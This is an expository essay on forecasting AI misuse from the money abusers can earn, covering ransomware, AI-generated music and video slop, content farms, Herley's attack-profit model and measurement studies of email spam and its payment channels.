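# Forecasting AI Misuse from Monetization Incentives

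## Two ways to forecast AI misuse

A forecast of AI misuse predicts how people will use AI systems to cause harm, and on what scale. Most forecasts start from the technology. Researchers test what a model can do, or help someone do, and treat a dangerous ability as a warning of future abuse. Fewer researchers start from the money and ask which kinds of abuse earn enough to be worth the effort. The two approaches can lead to sharply different forecasts, for example when comparing extortion software with pop songs.

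Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data so that a criminal gang can demand payment. AI can now do much of the technical work of a cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a campaign against about 30 organizations and estimated that AI had automated 80–90% of it. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* cites this case to show how quickly the change is happening. But ransomware gangs have mostly kept people in charge. *Beyond the Hype* (Lyne and MacColl, 2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, found limited evidence of ransomware groups successfully running autonomous attacks. Even in JADEPUFFER, a recent ransomware case that used an AI agent, a person directed the targeting, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage.

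Making a song, by contrast, takes no skill at all with Suno or Udio, services that turn a written prompt into a finished recording. Deezer, a music streaming company, estimated in April 2025 that it was receiving about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day, 18% of all uploads, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days more than half of everything delivered, as Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, announced for the company. Few people listen to these tracks. They account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. The attraction is the royalties. Streaming platforms pay musicians out of a finite pool, so every fake play that escapes detection takes money from somebody with real listeners. Deezer calls fraud the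 primary purpose of the uploads and withholds royalties on the manipulated streams it catches. (It also licenses its detection software to other companies, which gives it some reason to stress the problem.)

Ransomware is also profitable, but according to Lyne and MacColl, automating it adds little profit because the gangs already have more potential victims than they can use and their existing methods still work. Two hand-picked cases can't establish a general pattern of AI abuse, but they raise the question of how much that pattern depends on what abusers can earn and how much on what the technology allows.

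### What capability evaluations measure

Misuse here means a person or group using an AI system to deceive, defraud, harass or otherwise harm others, or to flood a service with worthless material for gain. This is consistent with *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which distinguishes misuse, where the user supplies the objective and the system may follow instructions faithfully, from misalignment, where the system's own behaviour departs from what people intended.

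A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or help a person do, under set conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one on fraud. Its researchers chose romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and wrote each scenario for non-technical individuals, technically skilled individuals and organised groups. They scored the answers of 14 language models in more than 20,000 runs, using criteria they developed with law-enforcement experts. Two separate scores recorded whether a fraudster could use the output directly and whether the model had gathered relevant information better than a basic web search would.

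The comparison with web search is a rough measure of uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than without it. An alarming result can mean little without such a baseline. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, describe a 2023 exercise in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise had not checked whether the students could have learned as much from Google. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear-cut results. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks uplift into a higher chance of success, a larger number of attacks and the ability to hit better-defended targets.

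*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the general idea into a formula:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

In this formula, a user's effective capability depends on what the user can do unaided, what the AI can do, and X, the outside access available to the assisted process. The formula is schematic, and it allows for the AI not helping. It leaves out what the user stands to gain, which is reasonable in a definition of capability, but a forecast of behaviour needs to include it.

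The better work on capability already contains some of what a forecast based on monetization incentives needs. Goldstein and Sastry divide the assessment of a malicious use into plausibility (whether the system can do it at all), performance (how well it does it) and observed use (whether people actually do it). Under performance they count reliability, ease of use and cost. If a model is expensive and finicky and produces malware no better than existing tools do, they consider the threat small even though the misuse is feasible. But an abuser's profit depends on revenue as well as cost.

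### Starting from the rewards

A demand-side forecast starts from the rewards open to abusers and the channels that pay them. The forecaster identifies where people are paid online, what behaviour each channel rewards, and whether AI makes that behaviour cheaper or more effective. This can work without much knowledge of who the abusers are. Renée DiResta, who contributed to Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), makes this point in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* about content farms, operations that mass-produce cheap material to earn advertising money or payouts. Because the farms exploit a gap between what content costs and what it earns, the operator's identity hardly matters, though it matters a great deal in a state-backed propaganda campaign.

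The best-known argument for forecasting from money concerns a different set of actors, the companies that profit from AI models. In *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is*, O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024) note that experts have a poor record of predicting where technology will go. But they argue that one class of AI risk can be known in advance, the risk that arises when a company's way of profiting from its model conflicts with the interests of society, and that anyone who studies only the model's capabilities will miss it. They cite Amazon as a precedent. In their research, the sponsored products that shoppers clicked most were on average 17% more expensive, and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon disputes a number of their conclusions and says the research overstates limited data.

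Even if the argument is right about Amazon, it concerns the incentives of AI companies and platforms, and does not show that spammers or fraudsters respond to money in the same way. But platforms sell advertising against whatever holds people's attention, and some share the proceeds with the people who post, so a company's decision about how to make money can also create income for abusers.

A similar complaint has come up in debates about AI systems that pursue their own goals. The forum post *Incentives and Selection* objects that many arguments about AI threats show that an AI could do something without showing that doing it would be profitable. The post is about the AI's incentives rather than a human user's, but it identifies the same gap between what an actor can do and what it will do.

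### How online abuse earns money

The most direct route is the platform payout, money a platform pays people who post on it, usually based on views or engagement. In December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 on his phone to make a fake news report of a coup in Paris. Weedon and colleagues report that it drew over 12 million views on Facebook, that President Macron tried and failed to have Meta remove it, and that it earned its maker €7. He had shown little interest in French politics. His earlier experiments included a rain of whales and a man putting his head into a futuristic haircutting machine, which had earned him about €10. After the coup video, he began selling lessons in AI video for roughly €10 an hour, more than the video had earned.

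Programmatic advertising is the automated buying and selling of advertising space, and advertisers often do not choose the sites they fund. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach found more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French alone. Their operators, who specialize in search rankings, try to get stories into Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on mobile phones. One invented story was about French banknotes ceasing to exist. Readers who open a story see advertisements, for which Google's AdSense service pays the site, in some cases thousands of euros a day.

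In affiliate marketing, a merchant pays a commission to whoever sent it a customer, whom it identifies through a tagged link. DiResta describes what she calls conversion spam, in which generic AI-generated posts lead viewers to affiliate links or other destinations, and software publishes the posts, tests different versions and rotates the links. The posts themselves need not earn anything as long as some viewers buy something.

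Subscriptions depend on a following, which an AI-generated person can now attract. Weedon and colleagues mention a medical student who made thousands of dollars from AI-generated influencers, attractive young women who posted in support of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. The creator of such influencers can sell subscriptions to their followers as well as show them advertisements.

In fraud, the money comes from the victim. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an employee who transferred about $26 million after an online meeting in which every other participant, including the supposed chief financial officer, was a computer-generated imposter. Besides deceiving the victim, a fraudster needs a cash-out, the step that turns a click, a stolen credential or a deceived victim into spendable money. Lyne and MacColl list cryptocurrency among the developments that made modern ransomware a business, because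 it gave gangs a cheap and reliable way to collect. CivAI adds that cryptocurrency helped the gangs obscure their transactions.

These routes differ in who can cut off the income. A platform can change its payout rules and an advertising network can drop a site, but no single company controls whether fraud is profitable.

### A strong and a weak version of the thesis

The claim that misuse follows money comes in two versions, and people who make it do not always say which one they mean.

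On the strong version, payouts explain the pattern of abuse and technical feasibility hardly matters. Lyne and MacColl come closest to this view, writing that "Money – not technology – is the primary driver of change" in cybercrime. They see most cybercriminals as followers who keep using whatever works, and who innovate only when it raises profits or restores profits lost to better defences. On this view, a new AI model changes little until the old methods stop paying. They make two exceptions, both involving data that gangs have already stolen. AI could help a gang sort through the data for material that gives it more leverage over its victim, and make more money from the data after the original attack.

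According to the weak version, capability determines what misuse is possible, and people choose among the possibilities according to the rewards. CivAI argues along these lines that AI lowers the cost of an attack and raises the value of what the attacker finds. Google DeepMind similarly suggests that wider access to generative tools may alter the "costs and incentives" behind manipulation. Weedon and colleagues offer a similar explanation for AI slop, which is low-effort AI-generated material produced in volume. Platforms were paying for attention long before generative AI, and the new tools made attention-grabbing material almost free to produce.

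Part of the disagreement is about what "feasible" means. The strong claim, that feasibility hardly matters, is easy to believe if "feasible" means that somebody has done a thing once in a laboratory, since many things are feasible in that sense and nobody bothers with them. The claim is much bolder if "feasible" means that an ordinary abuser can do the thing cheaply and reliably, because feasibility then already includes much of the cost of misuse.

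The two versions also make some of the same predictions, so some evidence cannot distinguish between them. If a platform stops paying for a type of content while the available models stay the same, both versions predict that this type of abuse will shrink or move elsewhere. They differ when payments stay the same and the tools improve. The strong version then predicts little change, while the weak version predicts new abuse wherever the better tools make a losing scheme profitable.

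Either version needs a limit on what counts as a reward. People also misuse AI for political advantage, revenge or sexual gratification. If all of these are rewards, the thesis means only that people act for reasons, and no observation could contradict it. The thesis is worth testing only if rewards are limited to money, or to attention that somebody can turn into money.

### Where, when and how much

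A forecast of misuse may be about where abuse will appear, when it will appear, or how much there will be. Getting one of these right doesn't guarantee getting the others right.

"Where" covers the type of abuse, the service it exploits and the audience it targets. Rewards look most promising as a guide here because they differ so visibly between places. Weedon and colleagues cite reported YouTube advertising rates of about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5–7 in the United States. From those figures alone, one would guess that a content farm in Lahore will write for Americans.

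The timing of misuse is harder to predict from rewards. Streaming services paid royalties for years before anyone could generate a song from a prompt, so a forecaster could not have used the existence of royalties to predict when the flood of AI tracks would begin. When a reward has long existed, forecasters have to predict the date from something else, such as a fall in the price of a tool or a change in enforcement.

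A forecast of how much AI misuse will occur depends heavily on what one counts. AI music makes up more than half of the tracks delivered to Deezer on a peak day, but at most 3% of streams. A forecaster who predicted either figure could be judged right or wrong depending on which one was used to check the forecast.

Goldstein and Sastry propose a related set of questions for observed misuse: what the application is, who the actor is, and how frequent the behaviour is. They describe a forecast that got the first two wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that if encryption source code became public, the Soviet Union would break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide from the police. The three questions don't cover timing separately, though it is often what a policymaker most wants to know.

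It also matters for anyone who calls a misuse rare, because a rare misuse can become common. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described the real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but "not yet widespread", although in experiments AI-generated content could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, were following a US midterm campaign in which AI-generated advertising had become a substantial business. Not all of these ads deceive, but many didn't disclose that AI had made them. Deepfakes of candidates were common enough that Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, named the Texas Democrat James Talarico as one of the most deepfaked. As her title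 indicates, the volume of advertising was again not a measure of its effect on voters.

The *International AI Safety Report* says that harms from scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity is limited. A forecaster can therefore often check whether a predicted type of abuse has occurred, but much less often whether the predicted amount was right.

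## The economics of a profitable abuse

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet few of them come to harm in any given year. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains this gap by what attackers can earn. Because two billion users far outnumber the attackers, they cannot all fit security engineers' traditional picture of one defender facing one determined attacker who tries every method until something works. An attacker who wants money also has to choose whom to attack and abandon methods that lose money.

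Herley states the condition as

$$E\{G\} - C > 0$$

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average covers every attempt, including the failures. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, as well as the break-in itself. People often treat the cost of an online attack as zero. Herley replies that if it were, criminals would attack every target all the time, and the puzzle would be why there is so little spam.

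### Why most feasible attacks never happen

Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets N adds very little to the cost:

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N)$$

Phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to collect passwords, is scalable because sending another million emails costs almost nothing. A non-scalable attack takes work on each target, such as researching a person's life or keeping up a conversation, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Internet users see scalable attacks every day, but Herley argues that most types of attack are non-scalable.

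An attacker who has to work on each target needs to choose targets well. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Even after decades of research, a mammogram is positive only about 14 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it. Most potential victims are therefore safe because attackers can't identify them.

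A single success can make a bad method look good. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that an attacker can get into by knowing the name of the owner's dog. This may work now and then, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* quantifies the disadvantage of working by hand. It starts from a spam campaign that researchers had measured, in which 350 million emails brought in about $2,800. At the minimum wage, that money would cover an hour of work on each of only 386 targets. Personalizing the emails might raise the response 4.5 times, but it would be profitable only if it added no more than a few thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email, which is less than any human writer would charge.

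Even a successful break-in may earn nothing. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen password usually needs a money mule, a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers. According to Herley, the supply of mules therefore limits the business, which would explain reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. His examples include the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent hours taking over his accounts and wiping his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account, but Herley thinks they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried.

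Some large-scale evidence supports the idea that costs restrain attackers in this way. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reasoned that if building an attack has a large fixed cost, mass attackers will reuse the attacks they have. The model predicts that these attackers will exploit only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures, the traces by which security software recognizes an attack, supported these predictions.

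Herley's condition has held up better than his judgement of what is profitable. He rated bank passwords as the best thing to steal from ordinary users and mentioned ransomware only as another possibility. Ransomware has since become a major criminal business, and its history in Lyne and MacColl's RUSI commentary fits his condition well. The gangs moved from individuals to organizations, which can afford larger ransoms, and had people run each attack and decide what to steal and how much to demand. Each target takes work, but the attacks are profitable because the victims have money and are easy to identify. A forecaster who had used Herley's condition with his list of income sources would have missed the growth of ransomware.

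### What happens when AI cuts the cost

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply the same reasoning to large language models. They describe attackers as having to choose between depth, meaning a lot of effort on one valuable target, and breadth, meaning a crude attack on millions. A model that can read and adapt to each victim's files might offer both, because it automates the work that made targeted attacks non-scalable. Their "toy" model of the value of an attack is

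$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of finding and building the attack}$$

The break-even point here is the number of victims at which an abusive activity stops losing money. It equals the development cost divided by the profit per victim.

Suppose finding a flaw in a program and building an attack on it costs $100,000, and each victim yields a profit of $2. The attacker needs 50,000 victims to break even. If AI cuts the development cost to $100, the attacker needs only 50. If the attack succeeds against 5% of users, a popular program with 10 million users yields 500,000 victims, which makes the attack profitable at either cost. An obscure program with 10,000 users yields 500 victims, which makes it profitable only at the lower cost.

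| Target | Victims | Profit if development costs $100,000 | Profit if development costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program | 500,000 | $900,000 | $999,900 |
| Obscure program | 500 | −$99,000 | $900 |

Cheaper development raises the profit from the popular program by only 11%, but it turns the obscure program from a hopeless target into a slightly profitable one. Carlini and colleagues conclude that attackers will turn to the "long tail", the many programs with few users each. They argue that without AI, an obscure program is probably much cheaper to attack than a popular one, but a program with a thousandth of the users does not cost a thousandth as much.

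Their other main prediction is that attackers will earn more per victim. Ransomware attackers make the same threat to everyone because everyone wants their data back, but many people have something they would pay more to keep private than to recover their data. A model could search each victim's files for it and base the demand on what it finds.

The researchers tested both ideas with the models of early 2025. In a long-public collection of half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, while the conventional tool cost $1.50. A stronger model also inferred that one employee was having an affair, the sort of secret a blackmailer looks for, but running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

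To test the long tail of software, researchers gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand and rated three as highly severe. The run cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, excluding labor. An attacker would have had to make at least nine cents from every user of a severely flawed extension to recover that $90.

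Carlini and colleagues judged that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to make a profit. They expected this to change soon, citing estimates that the price of a given level of model performance had already fallen by a factor of 9 to 900. They also argued that unreliable models are less of a problem for criminals than for most users, because an attacker who fails in a tenth of attempts loses about a tenth of the value.

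### How the prediction has held up

Tailored extortion has begun. Lyne and MacColl cite a security firm's report that a group called FulcrumSec used a language model to search stolen data for leverage while negotiating with its victim. In March 2026, a criminal marketplace named Leak Bazaar opened to make more money from data stolen in ransomware attacks. But in August 2026, Lyne and MacColl found little evidence that such practices were widespread.

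The predicted move to obscure software has less support. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) repeats the prediction and adds that a neglected component can serve as a way into more valuable systems, so an obscure target may be much more profitable than its number of users suggests. In May 2026, however, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that it believed AI had helped to develop. The target was a popular administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and the criminals were planning a mass attack, though their own errors probably got in the way. One case proves little, but the choice of target makes sense because, in the invented example, the popular program still earns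 over a thousand times as much as the obscure one after the fall in cost. Criminals with limited time will probably keep attacking popular software until those opportunities run out or take almost none of their time.

Small organizations may be losing a similar protection, which the AI security company Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls "attacker scarcity". A 50-person software company is fairly safe from expert hackers, however weak its defences, because the experts have better targets. In November 2026, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the 3AM ransomware group had run AI-automated attacks on schools. We would expect such victims from the break-even calculation, but ransomware gangs were already attacking schools before they had AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers one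 estimate of the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI, but a gang can use AI in every attack and still choose the same victims as before.

The number of attacks seems to have risen sharply. *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The News International, 2026) describes a wave of automated intrusions that people in the industry called "Black October". Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps organizations recover from attacks, reached full capacity on 29 October and began turning victims away. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) notes that not every security company reports being overwhelmed. Defenders were also dealing with many false alarms, according to *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), so their workload doesn't measure the number of attacks.

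The surge counts against Lyne and MacColl's prediction, made two months earlier, that the flaws AI could find were unlikely to change ransomware victimization much. They reasoned that gangs already had access to more victims than they needed. When the Cl0p gang used a single flaw to take data from over a thousand victims at once, it apparently struggled to manage them all. The events of October support that reasoning, because AI had made it cheaper to create victims and collecting the money had become the bottleneck. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, drawing on a Reuters report, describes a US company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands and was told to "wait patiently" until they had capacity.

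### A pool of money shared by everyone who posts

Platforms pay people who post AI-generated songs or videos, often from a pool shared with everyone else who posts. These people don't need to find a flaw or pick a victim. The economics also differ from those of an attack because each new item reduces what the others earn.

Suppose that a platform pays out a fixed amount P each month, that every item can expect an equal share, and that an item costs c to make and post, including the value of the poster's time. If there are N items, each earns P/N. As long as P/N is greater than c, another item makes a profit, and with free entry somebody will post it. This continues until an item earns only what it costs:

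$$\frac{P}{N} = c \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{P}{c}$$

With a pool of $1 million and a cost of $10 per item, people post 100,000 items. If a new tool halves the cost to $5, they post 200,000. If the cost stays at $10 and the platform doubles the pool to $2 million, they also post 200,000. Someone who sees only that the number of items has doubled cannot tell whether the cost fell or the pool grew. At one cent per item, the original pool would attract 100 million items.

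Comparing platforms can separate the two causes. Suppose one platform pays out $3 million a month and another $500,000, and anyone can make an item for either one at a cost of ten cents. The formula gives 30 million items on the first and 5 million on the second, a ratio of six, which matches the ratio of the payouts. If AI cuts the cost to one cent, the numbers become 300 million and 50 million, and the ratio is still six. The lower cost explains why both platforms have ten times as much material, but only the difference in payouts explains why the first has six times as much as the second.

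The same calculation works for a platform that pays per view if its audience watches a fixed amount. A billion views at $1 per thousand make a pool of $1 million, and doubling the rate doubles the pool.

This formula treats technical feasibility as a cost, which is infinite for an item that nobody can make and falls as tools improve. The formula therefore expresses the weak version of the thesis, in which capability and reward both matter. It also suggests why rewards should predict where abuse appears better than when it appears. At any one time, people can use much the same tools on every platform, but payouts differ between platforms. Over time, the cost of the tools may change much more than the payouts.

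The closest published argument is about phishing. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishers to fishermen in waters open to everyone. Newcomers arrive as long as phishing pays better than their other options, so phishers' total income eventually only equals their total costs, including the wages they could have earned elsewhere. A cheaper method enriches its first users, but the advantage soon disappears as others adopt it. In the paper's words, "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". The paper estimates that phishers took about $61 million a year from Americans, a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey estimate, but warns that its own figure could be off by a factor of two or more. Divided among the 113,000 participants another study counted in an underground market, that comes to about $540 each a year.

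Two of their conclusions carry over to AI slop. A growing volume of abuse may be a sign of poor returns, because people who earn less per item have to post more. The work will also probably move to places where other jobs pay badly, since people there will accept lower returns.

Unlike a fixed payout pool, the money available to phishers shrinks as more people phish, because victims lose their money and become more careful. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the total amount stolen to fall as phishing became easier. A platform's pool may also shrink if low-quality material drives away viewers or advertisers, and the number of items would then be lower than P/c.

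### Limits of the calculation

AI may reduce only part of the cost. If an item costs $9 to make and $1 in opening accounts and collecting the money, a tool that makes production free cuts the total from $10 to $1. The number of items can then rise at most tenfold on the same budget.

Attention is also limited, and people divide it unequally. On Deezer, AI tracks get a far smaller share of streams than of uploads. Where payouts depend on plays, people who post AI music are competing for a small share of the payout pool, except to the extent that they can fake plays.

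Detection works like a cut in the payout. If a platform withholds the money from nine items in ten and keeps it, the expected pay per item falls by 90%, and so does the number of items. In the example with a $1 million pool, the number falls from 100,000 to 10,000. But if AI also cuts the cost per item a thousandfold, from $10 to one cent, the number rises to 10 million, 100 times what it was before either change.

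A platform may not want strict enforcement. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that keeps a share of each item's earnings and can require creators to label AI content. As AI content improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to deregulation. The model is about labelling rather than fraud, but it shows why a forecaster can't treat the detection rate as fixed.

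Abusers can overestimate what they will earn. If everyone in the example believes that an item earns twice as much as it does, they will post 200,000 items instead of 100,000 and lose $5 on each. Herley and Florêncio think that something like this happens in phishing, where stories of easy money keep attracting newcomers to replace those who give up. They suggest that experienced phishers may do better by selling tools and services to beginners. The teenager in Burkina Faso did something similar when he began selling lessons in AI video.

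The formula also doesn't show how quickly people respond to an opportunity. Herley and Florêncio mention English privateers, who made unusually high profits from raiding Spanish and French ships after 1625. Competitors took about four years to eliminate those profits. Online abusers can probably move faster, but P/c alone can't be used to predict when they will act.

This economic analysis doesn't apply to people who aren't seeking money. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, espionage and national security among the reasons for cyberattacks, but leave these motives out of their model. Someone who makes a fake video to humiliate a former partner has no financial break-even point. Cheaper tools can make such abuse more common, but a change in payouts should have little effect on it.

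### Predictions that evidence can test

The two calculations, with these limits, lead to predictions that could turn out to be false:

1. Where people have access to the same tools, the amount of money-driven abuse should vary between platforms, countries and languages roughly in line with what they pay. Similar amounts on platforms with very different payouts would count against the model.
2. If a platform cuts its payments while the tools stay the same, abuse there should fall. Some of it may reappear on another platform or take another form, which researchers call displacement.
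3. If the tools get cheaper while payments stay the same, the volume should rise, but earnings per item should fall and high profits should not last.
4. A surge should follow a fall in cost or a rise in payouts. The first demonstration that something is possible should matter much less.
5. Attackers should move towards smaller victims and less popular software as costs fall, though later than the break-even point alone would suggest, because the larger targets still pay better.
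6. AI should increase criminal income most where it relieves a bottleneck. A gang with more victims than it can handle gains more from automated negotiation than from another way of breaking in.
7. Abuse that is easy to carry out but has no way of earning money should remain rare, except among people with other motives.

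## What measurements of email spam and earlier content farms showed

The 350 million spam emails in Herley's calculation came from an experiment in *Spamalytics* (2008). Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took over a small part of Storm, a spam network, and measured how often its spam led to a sale. Before 2008, outsiders could only guess at that rate. A security expert at IBM had said that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day", but there was no public data to check the claim.

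### A campaign measured from the inside

Storm was a botnet, a network of infected computers that its owners controlled remotely. Most of these computers, called workers, sent the spam. A few master servers sent them message templates and address lists through other infected computers, called proxies. The researchers infected eight of their own computers, which became proxies, and changed the links in the instructions that passed through them. The workers sent spam as usual, but anyone who clicked a changed link reached the researchers' copy of the online pharmacy that Storm was advertising.

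The copy of the site had the same products and shopping cart as the original. When a visitor clicked "Checkout", the copy showed an error message and the researchers counted a sale, so they never handled anyone's card details. Each link carried its own identifier, which helped them discard visits from security companies' automated crawlers. The researchers argued that the experiment only reduced harm, because Storm would have sent the same emails without them.

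The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that Storm's workers had orders to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

More than three-quarters of the emails failed before they reached a spam filter. The researchers could not count how many of the rest reached an inbox, but in their own test accounts Gmail let through about seven in 100,000 and Hotmail none. About one visitor in 376 tried to buy something. The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products.

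Kanich and colleagues also measured responses to the fake electronic postcards that Storm used to spread, replacing the malicious program with a harmless one. About one postcard email in 265,000 led somebody to run the program, compared with one purchase for every 12.4 million emails advertising pills. The team estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day to the botnet.

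### What an email was worth

The campaign brought in $7.86 per million emails. A spammer usually kept only part of this. Most worked on commission for affiliate programmes, businesses that ran the online shop, took the payments and shipped the goods. With a commission of 50%, the break-even price of delivery was

$$\frac{0.5 \times \$2{,}731.88}{347.59 \text{ million emails}} \approx \$3.93 \text{ per million}$$

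The market price for delivery was a little under $80 per million emails. At $80, the campaign would have cost about $27,800 to send and earned a commission of $1,366. To break even, the spammer would have needed about 570 sales or a delivery price 20 times lower.

These figures are rough because they rest on only 28 would-be buyers, some of whom might never have paid. But the conclusion holds even if sales were somewhat higher. If 40 people had bought instead of 28, the break-even price would have been $5.61. If repeat orders, which the researchers could not observe, also made up 30% of all sales, as a later study of online pharmacies found, the break-even price would rise to about $8, still a tenth of the going rate.

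Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners were selling the pills themselves, since the pharmacy emails and the fake postcards went to nearly identical mixes of email providers. Owners wouldn't have to pay the retail price for sending spam. Their main cost would be developing and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed was roughly the cost of two or three good programmers. The whole pharmacy campaign might have brought in $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously, based on the researchers' estimate that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's activity. This was far less than millions of dollars a day, but enough to support a small business.

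Herley's profit condition can explain who sent these emails, because sending the same email made money for someone who owned a botnet and lost money for someone who rented one. Technical feasibility can't explain it, since anyone with $28,000 could have had the emails sent.

Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, but later evidence from the sellers' own records shows a substantial business. Krebs on Security's *PharmaLeaks* (2012) describes the leaked accounts of three large affiliate programmes, which processed more than $170 million of orders over four years. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion. A forecaster who used that cost to estimate spam revenue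 would have overestimated it about a hundredfold.

### How the money reached the sellers

On 27 October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent an advertisement for Viagra. Its link used a web address registered with a Russian company. A computer in China directed the visitor to a shop hosted in Brazil, which passed the buyer on to a payment page in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai in India.

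*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) studied the whole spam business. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and looked for shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They found only 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands behind 69,002 web domains, and tried to buy something from each major programme or brand. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 got as far as a bank's authorization, and 13 banks handled them. When the researchers weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods.

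The 95% figure depends on the assumption that all the shops in a programme used the same bank. The test purchases supported this, with two exceptions. The figure also excludes pornography and gambling, which were other popular subjects of spam.

The banks were a weak point because they were hard to replace as well as few in number. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar. Replacing a web server was also quick and cheap. A new merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. Many programmes changed banks in the four months after the main study, but when the researchers made further purchases, they found only one bank they hadn't seen before.

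Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. They expected a few test purchases to be enough to update the list of these banks faster than the sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when the accounts closed

Companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting soon tried something similar. They bought fake versions of their own products and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which identified the seller's bank. The bank then had to challenge the complaint or stop the payments. Krebs on Security reports that banks that did neither faced escalating fines. In 2011 Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and tightened its rules.

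To measure the effects of complaints, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, placed 429 successful orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes over about two years, and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account that drew a complaint went out of use within 30 days. They also looked at what happened to their next orders after an account went out of use, whether or not it had drawn a complaint.

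| Result of the next orders | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Payment through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further successful purchase | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints were associated with a change of bank among both software sellers and pharmacies. They were associated with more failures to sell anything at all only among software sellers, while the pharmacies mostly switched banks. The software comparison is based on 16 accounts.

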